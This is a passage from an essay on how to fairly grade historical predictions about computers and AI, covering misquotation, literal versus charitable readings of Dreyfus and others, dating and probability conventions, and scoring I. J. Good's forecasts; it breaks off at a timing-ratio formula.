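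People often quote Thomas Watson of IBM as saying in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." Fred Shapiro, editor of the Yale Book of Quotations, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record its researchers had found of this quotation was in a 1981 book of misguided predictions.

The line probably grew out of a true story. In April 1953, Thomas Watson Jr. told IBM's stockholders that the company had taken plans for one model, the IBM 701, to about 20 potential customers. It expected five orders and got 18. If so, five was a sales estimate for one expensive scientific machine on one trip, and people turned it into a forecast for every computer in the world as they repeated the story.

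The versions also differ on who said it and when. Shapiro says the line is usually attributed to Watson Jr. in 1943. A biography from the IEEE Computer Society credits his father, also called Thomas Watson, and marks the line "probably apocryphal". Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reproduces a version dated 1958. These differences are a warning sign, because a writer who had seen an original source would know the speaker and the date.

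The line has probably lasted because it resembles things people did believe. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a 1963 Business Week report that the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten machines would satisfy everyone. In 1946, Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, thought it "very possible" that one computer would be enough for the whole country. The Computer History Museum reports that IBM originally forecast sales of 50 for its 650 computer but produced nearly 2,000. A scorer who wants an example of IBM's caution should use that forecast, because IBM actually made it.

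### How shortening removes doubt

Quoting only part of a prediction usually makes its author sound more certain. The bold claim tends to be in the main clause, with the conditions in an "if" clause or the next sentence, and people who want a striking quotation take only the claim. Later writers then copy the short version without having seen the rest.

In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that developing a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He added that this applied only if somebody built one within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Shortened to "in 20 years", the forecast loses its range, its condition and its only indication of probability. If a grader reads "odds on" as 55%, then Good gave his range a probability of at most 55%, and a miss gives him a Brier score of no more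 than 0.30. A grader who sees only the short version and reads it as 90% will give him 0.81 for a miss.

In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He thought this left five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". A reader who misses that remark could think he endorsed 1980 as the date.

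Shortened quotations can also misrepresent critics and worriers, including Wiener, whose passage on unemployment circulates in shortened versions. In a 1965 report attacking the AI research of the day, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the methods then in use. Without that qualification, his statements seem to rule out achievements that he had left open.

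Shortening a quotation occasionally makes a prediction milder. When the Los Angeles Times repeated the disputed Minsky forecast, it left out the claim that the machine would educate itself to genius level within months. A scorer should keep the whole passage with each prediction so graders can see what a short quotation leaves out.

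## Literal and charitable readings

Early writers on thinking machines used words such as "think" and "computer" loosely and often left out the limits they had in mind, so graders have to decide what each prediction claims. They can read it literally and grade the words exactly as written, or read it charitably and grade the most reasonable claim the author could have meant, given the context. The choice of reading can determine whether a prediction is graded as a success or a failure.

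### Finding a claim that events can test

Armstrong and Sotala try to turn each prediction into a checkable claim about behaviour. Most questions people ask about AI, such as whether it will be dangerous or replace human workers, are partly about what machines will do. People can also agree on what a machine did even if they disagree about whether it was thinking.

Some predictions need little interpretation. Armstrong and Sotala see nothing to change in Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Judging by the arguments over Turing's own forecast, though, even this one probably needs a rule about judges and time limits. In other predictions, the testable part is hard to find. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote of an "Omega point" in 2040, and a grader has to read the paper closely to work out what would count as one.

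A philosophical argument may imply a testable claim that its author never stated. Searle's Chinese Room argument, for example, is not about behaviour. But if algorithms alone can never produce consciousness, and being conscious makes it easier to seem conscious, then an AI made by modifying a human brain should be more likely to seem conscious than one built from algorithms. Armstrong and Sotala would grade that claim even if Searle rejected it.

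Armstrong and Sotala also replace some claims with weaker ones. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and proof rules that includes arithmetic and that a machine could follow, one can build a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system." The system cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas held that a person can see this and the machine cannot. Armstrong and Sotala replace his conclusion with the claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with.

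They also point out that Lucas assumed, without saying so, that a real program on a real computer behaves more like a perfect logical system than like a person. People hold inconsistent beliefs and still reason, and nobody has written a Gödel sentence for a human.

Armstrong and Sotala prefer the weaker claim because it is useful and more likely to be true. That suits someone who wants to learn about future AI from old papers, but it is a poor way to grade Lucas's prediction. He said thinking machines were impossible, so he should not get full credit if programmers merely have trouble with self-reference. A grader who extracts a weaker claim should record the original alongside it.

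Armstrong and Sotala warn against using this procedure to help one side. They cite the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's satirical advice on winning arguments, which begins by telling readers to exaggerate an opponent's claims and narrow their own. A grader who likes Lucas could replace his claim with the weaker one that self-reference causes problems, which would be hard to refute. A grader who dislikes him could replace it with the stronger one that machines never do any mathematics, which would be easy to refute.

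A narrow claim may also rule out very little. Bruce Edmonds, a researcher on complex systems, argued that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A program could still beat every human in every situation that humans ever meet, although the claim seems at first to rule out AI altogether. Because almost any future would satisfy this prediction, it deserves little credit.

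### Arguments for each reading

The main argument for literal readings is that they stop authors and their admirers from rescuing a failed prediction by explaining afterwards what it really meant. Graders are also likely to agree more often, because they have fewer judgments to make. To check whether a computer was world chess champion by 1967, they only need to look up who held the title.

A literal reading misjudges a prediction when its author meant something else. The librarian Mortimer Taube, an early critic of AI, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He was apparently not denying that a machine could choose good moves, but any chess program seems to refute his claim if it is read literally. Literal readings can also be too lenient, since no outcome could contradict Minsky's remark that machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime.

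Charitable readings can correct for changes in language. In the early twentieth century, for example, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. Charitable readings also take account of limits that the author stated nearby. Simon, for instance, discussed what machines could technically do and then what it would be economical to have them do.

Graders can use a charitable reading to settle what an unclear sentence means, but they should not credit its author with an insight the author never had. Otherwise, they risk revising a failed prediction until it comes true. Muehlhauser avoids this when he assesses Taube's argument that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition. He notes that a charitable reader could treat it as an early version of a better argument by Dreyfus. He still finds Taube's argument unpersuasive, because Taube gave little reason to think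 that computers could not have something like intuition.

### Dreyfus on what digital computers cannot do

The grade Dreyfus deserves depends heavily on what he meant by "digital computer". *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compares AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. The RAND Corporation published the paper, which grew out of a talk he gave there in 1964.

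Dreyfus argued that AI research repeatedly went from early success to unexpected difficulties and then disappointment. He thought people avoided these difficulties by using abilities that programs lacked. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because the rest of the board stays at the edge of attention and makes the area around the rook look interesting. A reader settles the meaning of each word only as far as necessary. A program that needs an exact meaning for every word will go round in a circle, since each word's meaning depends on the others.

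He also argued that no list could include every fact that might matter in everyday life. In a horse race, for example, a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, and if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas:

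| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, easily calculated proofs | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder proofs | Very limited success |

He concluded that significant developments in the non-formal and complex formal areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

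Taken literally, this prediction is false. Digital computers now beat the best human players at chess and Go, and they translate ordinary text well. The language models that fooled most of the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments also run on digital computers.

Muehlhauser takes Dreyfus to be talking about the programming methods of the time, which applied explicit rules to symbols, and reaches a much more favourable verdict. He finds Dreyfus's criticisms of those methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also admits that he will never know what he would have thought of the paper if he had not known what happened over the next 50 years.

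Parts of the paper support this reading. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, which would include the brain. He thought such a simulation was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the necessary equations and solving them would take far too long. He also wrote that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and better programs would bring. His vocabulary was not unusual. At the 1961 panel discussion, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need "a different type of computer than any we have today".

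Other passages suggest that he did mean the machine. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer "by definition" lacks the human tolerance for ambiguity, and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply by the MIT AI researcher Papert (1968), quotes a later article in which Dreyfus explained that he was arguing against digital computers, not all computers, since the brain was one. Shannon had imagined a machine in which no single component had a simple, easily described job, and today's neural networks fit that description quite well. But they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out, so it is hard to say that he was waiting for them.

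Dreyfus expected computers to have little success at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely that way. A fair grader would therefore mark him wrong about digital computers, largely right that the methods of the 1960s would fail at language and perception, and wrong about chess on both the literal and charitable readings.

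Papert also argues that Dreyfus used "intelligence" in two senses. The program at the racetrack will sometimes miss a deciding fact, but so will any human gambler. If intelligence means never missing anything important, Dreyfus was right that digital computers cannot have it, but neither can people. The racetrack argument does not show that computers cannot reach ordinary human ability. A grader should take "intelligence" to mean ordinary human ability, since that is what Dreyfus told researchers they would not reach.

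Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine Dreyfus's paper as one of five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In *AI prediction case study 2*, an online post of their analysis, they call Dreyfus an intelligent outsider with no specific expertise in AI. They find his criticisms "astoundingly prescient", especially about ambiguity in language, and credit him with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade. In their view, his main mistake was pushing his predictions to extremes. He also failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems he described.

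Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to consider such reinterpretations. Muehlhauser relies on the 1965 text, so his reading does not depend on later reinterpretations.

### The argument over chess

Armstrong and colleagues give Dreyfus credit for predicting, among other things, that decent chess computers were still a long way off. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and his critics thought a computer had refuted him within two years. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, and lost in 37 moves, according to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a database of the program's games.

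Papert had arranged the match. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. According to Papert, Dreyfus indignantly replied that he had been misquoted, because he had been stating a fact and not making a prediction. Papert noted that "no program can" may mean either that no existing program does something or that none ever could.

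The grammar of Dreyfus's claim supports a literal reading, which is more favourable to him than the context is. In the same sentence he remarked that the world championship was only two years away, so he seems to have been describing the state of the art in 1965 and mocking Simon's forecast. Even as a statement of fact, his claim was doubtful, because a few pages earlier he had mentioned a program that played two "passable amateur games" in 1957.

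But Dreyfus made other claims about chess that he cannot defend in this way. He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he called this only a practical objection in the case of chess. After his defeat, he returned to the subject in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), where he calls himself a "rank amateur" and argues that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving. He thought this was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers, so by 1972, at least, he was making a prediction.

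Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had said digital computers could not achieve. If it was, Dreyfus's theory had already failed. If it was not, because the program was merely a good tournament player, then Dreyfus had ruled out only superhuman performance and had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary people.

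The score depends on how strong a player the grader counts as "decent". ChessBase, a chess software company, reports that in 1967 the program beat a player rated 1500 and won a Class D prize at a local tournament, which put it at about the level of a local club player. If "decent" means club strength, Dreyfus's prediction, which Armstrong and colleagues count as correct, failed almost at once. If it means master strength, the prediction held until the 1980s. Neither threshold is unreasonable, so the grader has to choose one before looking up the results.

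Later writers have exaggerated Hubert Dreyfus's claim about chess programs. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old child. In his 1965 paper, he reported only that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular program in October 1960.

A prediction that something will *never* happen can be proved false but never confirmed, the opposite problem to a forecast without a deadline. Readers who commented on the online case study argued about whether "never" claims are testable. One suggested dividing them into shorter periods. For example, the claim that no computer will ever beat the world chess champion in a match was right at the end of 1967, 1977 and 1987 and wrong at the end of 1997, so it scores three out of four.

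That score looks good, but anyone who always predicts little change would have earned the same. Another reader made this point about Dreyfus, calling him a "professional naysayer" from whom forecasters could learn little. Others replied that he had also given the right reasons. This defence is fair for his writing on language but weaker for chess, where search worked much better than he expected.

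### Claims that nobody has tested

Some statements are clear enough to grade but should not count as right or wrong. The most common are conditional predictions ("if A, then B"), which remain untested until A happens. After that, the prediction is right if B follows within the time allowed and wrong if it does not. In formal logic, such a statement is true whenever A is false, but a grader who followed that convention would give authors credit for predictions whose conditions were never met.

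In 1959, Good predicted that once somebody designed a good enough machine, it could design an even better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" occur in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. This prediction can't be tested until such a machine exists. A grader therefore has to define "good enough" without referring to the explosion. Otherwise, whenever a machine failed to start one, defenders could say it had not been good enough.

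A condition should excuse a failed forecast only if it could have made a difference. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion unless the rules barred computers from competing. In 1967 the best program was winning prizes in Class D, so even if there had been a ban, it would not have been the reason the program was not champion.

Warnings are often conditional even if nobody says so. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse within five years usually means that it will collapse if nobody repairs it. If the city repairs the bridge and it stands, the warning is untested, and it may have prevented the collapse. If the city does nothing and the bridge stands for five years, the warning was wrong.

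This excuse is easy to abuse, because somebody nearly always does something after a warning. A grader should mark a failed warning as untested only if there is evidence that people acted before the deadline and did enough to have plausibly prevented the harm. It does not matter whether they acted because of the warning, since the condition was only that nobody would act. Graders can also look at similar cases. If other cities left bridges of the same design alone and none collapsed, the engineer was probably wrong. Graders will need this rule for the dispute over Wiener's warning about unemployment.

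Dreyfus's warning passes the test more easily. He argued that AI would stall if researchers kept to their methods. Muehlhauser found that researchers hardly responded to his criticism, and often misrepresented it when they did. Since his warning did not lead them to change their methods, there is little reason to excuse or discount the outcome when scoring his prediction.

Advice can also look like a forecast. Dreyfus wrote that in the short run "we must think" of cooperation between people and digital computers. Although the sentence refers to the future, he was recommending a course of action. A grader can identify such cases by asking whether the author would have been wrong if nobody had followed the advice. Dreyfus would not have been, so the grader should mark statements like his as untested and leave them out of the hit rate.

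Advice often comes with a prediction about what will happen if people take it or ignore it, and the grader can score that prediction separately as a conditional. For example, Dreyfus said a chess player who could have a machine work through the alternatives in a promising position would be a formidable opponent. This claim became testable once players could consult chess programs during a game.

### Two sets of criteria and two scores

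No single reading is right for every author, so a grader should use two. Before looking at outcomes, the grader writes strict resolution criteria based on the literal reading and generous ones based on the charitable reading. Each set of criteria must describe a possible outcome that would show the author was wrong.

For Dreyfus's claim about translation, the strict criterion might be that he is wrong if any digital computer translates newspaper articles well enough for an ordinary reader to rely on the translations. The generous one might be that he is wrong only if a program built from dictionaries and hand-written rules does so. He is wrong on the strict criterion, but he has a good case on the generous one because the programs that made machine translation reliable learned from large collections of text instead of following hand-written rules.

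A grader must make the same allowances for every author. The simplest way is to write them as general rules, since a grader who decides case by case will probably make more allowances for authors who now seem wise. For example, a grader might read every author's technical terms as referring to the technology of the time, and count every dated prediction as correct if it comes true up to 50% late. The first rule would then apply to Simon as well as Dreyfus, and the second to anyone who warned of a disaster by a certain date as well as to optimists.

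The grader should report each author's literal and charitable scores, along with the number of untested statements. If one author does better than another on both scores, the choice of reading does not affect their ranking. If their order depends on the reading, the grader should say so instead of averaging the scores, because an average would hide that difference.

Literal and charitable scores can differ widely even when the predictions are recent and fairly specific. Luu graded nine predictions about technology, most of them covering the next five to ten years, that Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon who later worked at Google, published in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of nine (50%) when the predictions were graded as written, but between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%) when they were graded on whether he had the general direction right.

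Yegge thought readers discussing Luu's review had been too generous, and gave himself a lower score than Luu had. His two scores also show why graders should compare only scores reached in the same way. The best score Luu gave anyone on Wikipedia's list of futurists was 10%, also based on what they wrote, so Yegge's 50% puts him well ahead. Yegge would look like the worse forecaster if the same 50% were compared with the 86% that Kurzweil claims for his own disputed record.

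## Supplying missing dates and probabilities

After deciding what a prediction claims, a grader may still have to supply a missing deadline or probability. This choice can change the score as much as the choice between a literal and a charitable reading.

### Two rules for dating loose forecasts

People who predict human-level AI often say something like "within thirty years" or "during this century" instead of naming a year. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains how he reduced each statement in the dataset he analysed with Sotala to a single "median" year. If a statement gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If it gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he took that year. Otherwise he generally took whatever date it gave, even if that date was for an AI below or above human level.

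AI Impacts infers one or both of two dates from each statement. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year for which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year for which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. A forecast that AI will arrive in about 2045 gives 2045 for both, but many statements give only one.

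Suppose one person said in 1960 that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years, and another says that it will not arrive by 2080. The two rules give these results:

| Statement | Armstrong's median year | AI Impacts' years |
|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" (said in 1960) | 1975 if it is a range, 1990 if it is an end-date | Probable by 1990; no improbable year |
| "Not by 2080" | 2080, the only date given | Improbable until 2080; no probable year |

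Under Armstrong's rule, the date assigned to "within thirty years" depends on whether the phrase means a range or an end-date, which he judged by reading extracts from the sources. AI Impacts points out that people who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but his rule could date their predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong's published criteria do not mention denials such as "not by 2080". He used only dates that people gave and midpoints of ranges, so the only date his rule could assign to this denial is 2080. A sceptic who expects AI in 2300 would then count as expecting it in 2080.

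AI Impacts' rule avoids this mistake, but it gives the same result for someone who expects AI in 2081 and someone who thinks it will never arrive. The result also depends on which year the author happened to discuss. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before 3000, the rule assigns a probable year of 3000, even if that person expects AI within decades.

The choice of rule matters less for a whole dataset than for a single statement. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, Armstrong's rule gives a median year of 2030, while the median probable year is 2037 and the median improbable year is 2033.

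Both rules are meant to summarise opinion, but a grader needs a deadline. If human-level AI had arrived in 1985, the 1960 forecast of "within thirty years" would have come true, but a median year of 1975 would make it look ten years too early. AI Impacts' years work better for grading. A forecast that AI will arrive fails if the probable year passes without it, and a forecast that it won't arrive fails if AI comes before the improbable year.

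Midpoints are especially misleading for wide ranges. McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" has a midpoint of 252 years, or 2229. But someone who gives such a range is probably thinking in multiples, so the geometric mean is a better middle value: √(5 × 500) = 50 years, or 2027. Grading McCarthy's estimate is of little use in any case, because it would be right if AI arrived at any time between 1982 and 2477.

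Armstrong also posted a copy of the data without his estimates. He encouraged others to date the statements themselves, decide on their criteria in advance and publish the results even if they differed from his. A grader with a smaller collection can similarly ask a second person to date each statement independently.

### I. J. Good's four forecasts

Good forecast the arrival of very capable machines at least four times between 1959 and 1970, and expressed his uncertainty differently each time.

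In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by 1½. The report is based on a lecture he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958. If the grader counts from the lecture, the range runs from April 1972 to December 1988.

The range applied only if somebody built the brain within 100 years, which Good considered "odds on", so the forecast contains two claims that need separate grades. The "odds on" claim is right if somebody builds such a brain by 2058 and wrong otherwise. The range can no longer be right, because nobody built one by the end of 1988, but it is wrong only if somebody builds one by 2058 and is otherwise untested. A grader who thinks that today's AI systems qualify as really useful artificial brains can already mark the range wrong and the "odds on" claim right.

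*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a scenario in which people build a machine with the potential of "the baby Newton and better", educate it and ask it to design a larger one, after which science develops explosively. "For what it is worth", Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion, but gave no margin of error for the date.

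Read literally, this forecast had a deadline of 1978. A charitable grader could apply the factor of 1½ from Good's earlier forecast, dividing and multiplying the 16 years by it to get about 11 and 24 years, or a range from 1972 to 1986. The forecast fails under both readings. The year 1978 is also exactly 20 years after the IBM lecture, so Good had probably not changed his central estimate.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The deadline is the same whichever date is used, because he named a century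 instead of a number of years.

By 1970 Good had moved his prediction to a later date. Muehlhauser quotes him as predicting an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The abstract of the article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), gives only "within a few decades", so anyone grading the abstract alone would have to guess the range.

The "± 10" is also ambiguous. If Good meant firm limits, he was almost certain that the machine would arrive by 2004. If he meant one standard deviation, as statisticians often do, and his uncertainty followed a bell curve, he gave the range a 68% probability and left a 16% chance that the machine would arrive after 2004.

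| Forecast | Event | Range of years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1988 | Range missed; wrong or untested |
| 1962 | Machine-led explosion in science | 1978, or 1972–1986 if charitable | Wrong |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine that is the last necessary invention | By the end of 2000 | Wrong |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |

These four forecasts mostly repeat one belief about how hard the problem was, so a grader should not treat them as four independent failures. The events differ, but Good thought they would come close together, because a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was nearly good enough to start the explosion. AI Impacts removed repeated predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart, a rule that would leave at most two of these four.

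The dates still show how Good changed his mind. Between 1958 and 1970, his central estimate moved 16 years later, from 1978 to 1994. A collector who found only the 1970 article would think him more cautious than a collector who found only the 1962 essay would.

### Turning words into probabilities

To calculate a Brier score for Good's 1965 forecast, a grader has to convert "more probable than not" into a number. Intelligence agencies have studied this problem because governments act on their reports, which use similar phrases.

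*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a March 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who worked on estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

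Kent and a colleague responded by assigning percentages to five terms. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and listed "may" as a synonym. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. According to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how far people agreed. He collected questionnaires from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who chose a percentage for each of a list of expressions. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. The analysts' answers compare with Kent's percentages as follows:

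| Expression | Kent's percentage | Analysts' most common answer | Share of analysts within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 93 ± 6 | 90 | 99% |
| Probable / probably | 75 ± 12 | 75 | 90% |
| Better than even chance | – | 60 | 78% |
| May | None | 50 | 73% |
| Possible / possibly | None | 50 | 53% |
| Serious possibility | None | 60 | 49% |
| Probably not | 30 ± 10 | 20 | 85% |

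People therefore agreed fairly well on "probably" but not on "possibly". Other researchers have found less agreement. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. Wark also found that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts, so a writer's colleagues may read a phrase as more confident than outsiders do.

The closest phrase to Good's in Wark's survey is "better than even chance". The forecast failed, so a higher reading gives it a worse Brier score:

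| Reading of "more probable than not" | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The analysts' "better than even chance" | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Kent's "probable" | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Strictly, "more probable than not" excludes 0.5, so 0.25 is a lower limit. Reading the phrase as 0.75 more than doubles Good's penalty.

A reading of 0.5 to 0.6 seems fairer than 0.75. Good wrote extensively about probability and, in the same article, counted himself among those who define reasoning as logic plus probability, so he would probably have written "probable" if he had meant it. He also applied the phrase to two claims together, that somebody would build the machine and that it would be the last necessary invention. The two claims together can't be more likely than either one alone, so a grader who scores only the building of the machine should use a probability at least as high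 as the one for both.

Good's article also contains a more confident forecast, rarely quoted, that large computers would "surely" have reached a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. If "surely" means 95%, this forecast receives a penalty of 0.90, far more than his famous forecast receives on any of the readings above.

Minsky's 1961 statement that machines "may" surpass us is harder to score. Kent's scheme would assign it no probability. Wark's analysts would read it as about 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not the event happens by the deadline. Since that score contains no information about Minsky's judgment, it makes more sense to leave the statement out of the average.

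A grader might prefer to keep the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one. The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* shows that no single-number score can do the same for forecasts given as a range. The grader can instead report the Brier score at both ends of the range, for example "0.25 to 0.56" for Good, and check whether the difference affects any conclusion.

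### Asking several readers

A table of phrases ignores the rest of the document, where an author may add reasons or doubts. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method that uses the context. It has four steps:

1. Extract every unconditional forecast from a document under a fixed procedure, keeping close to the original wording.
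2. Give several readers the document and ask what probability it implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. If the document sets no time limit, supply one. Average their answers.
3. Ask other people, who have not seen the document or the probabilities, to find out whether each event happened.
4. Score the average probabilities as if the author had stated them.

Lehner and colleagues tried this on 14 documents about international politics. Nine came from Stratfor, a company that sells political analysis, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. Six employees of MITRE, an American research organisation, read the documents, and three of them read all 14.

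The documents contained 237 forecasts, and a majority of readers assigned a probability to all but one. The statistic for agreement among the three main readers was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's averaged 62%. They disagreed more about some vague statements. For example, the three readers inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% from one estimate about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The people checking outcomes then disagreed about whether Turkey had done it.

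When two checkers both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues could settle 187 of the forecasts, and 115 of those had come true. The average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for those that did not. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.36, not much better than the 0.50 from always saying 50%.

The documents did much better on calibration. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The documents missed this standard by 11 percentage points on average. For instance, readers gave 51 events a probability of about 90%, and 41 of them (80%) happened. Studies in which experts gave their own numerical probabilities found similar calibration.

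Lehner and colleagues blame the poor error score on which events the documents covered. The documents' writers tended to leave out obvious events and mention ones they thought probable, so most inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 75% probability would have an average gap of 0.375 between forecast and outcome.

Early writers on thinking machines chose their own subjects, so a low average Brier score may mean only that an author preferred easy questions. Calibration would be a fairer measure, but it requires many forecasts at each level of probability, and few of these authors left enough.

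Readers may also find it hard to separate what a text implies from what they know happened. To check this, Lehner and colleagues had readers assess three of the documents before the events were due, and calibration was about the same as for the others. Readers can understand a report and still disagree with it. In a later study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, some readers moved their own beliefs in the opposite direction to what a report implied.

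A researcher applying the method to Good's article would give several people the full text and ask what probability Good meant to convey. Readers with no knowledge of AI's history would be best, though they are increasingly hard to find. The method doesn't cover conditional predictions, so it would leave out many warnings about what machines will do if people use them carelessly.

### Predictions with no date

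An undated prediction can come true but can never fail, so if a grader counts only resolved predictions, every undated one counted will be a success.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and within 100 years it is 87%. Somebody who predicts the event without giving a date will probably be right eventually, even if they know nothing about when or why it will happen.

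Imagine an author who made ten undated predictions in 1950. By 2026 four had come true, after 10, 20, 40 and 70 years. The author's record depends on how the grader treats them:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only resolved predictions | 4 out of 4 (100%) |
| Leave out undated predictions | No score |
| Infer a deadline of 25 years | 2 out of 10 (20%) |
| Infer a deadline of 50 years | 3 out of 10 (30%) |
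| Report as unresolved | 4 true after 10 to 70 years; 6 unresolved after 76 years |

Leaving out undated predictions is simple and treats all authors alike, but it can discard most of what an author said. In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that even if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed. Computers now do all of this, but he gave no date. A grader who leaves out these remarks loses some of Good's best predictions but still scores his mistaken guess of 1978. Wiener seldom gave dates, so a grader who left out his undated predictions would have very little to score.

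A grader can keep an undated prediction in the record by inferring a deadline, and some texts give enough context to do this. Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". In the same talk he gave ten years for several narrower achievements, so he presumably meant longer than that, but not centuries. When Minsky wrote "within our lifetime" in 1961, he was 33. A man of that age could expect to live roughly another 40 years, which suggests a deadline of about 2000, but Minsky died in 2016. A grader should choose between 2000 and 2016 before checking what machines could do by either date.

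Readers disagree about how long even "next few years" is. When Wark asked, 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five. Phrases about decades are probably no clearer. If the context doesn't clarify the phrase, the grader can only impose a standard deadline, which should be the same for every author. The grader should then repeat the calculation with a shorter and a longer deadline to see whether the ranking depends on that choice. An author could rank first with a 25-year deadline and last with a 75-year one.

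The best default is to report predictions as unresolved, with the time elapsed, because this adds the fewest assumptions. It gives no overall score, but readers can see that an author's successes took 70 years or that most of the predictions are still open. A grader who needs a hit rate can add one based on inferred deadlines, as long as it is kept separate from the rate for predictions whose authors set their own deadlines.

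### How late a prediction was

A deadline divides predictions into hits and misses, but a miss by one year differs from a miss by a century. The timing ratio measures this difference:

timing ratio = years elapsed ÷ years promised

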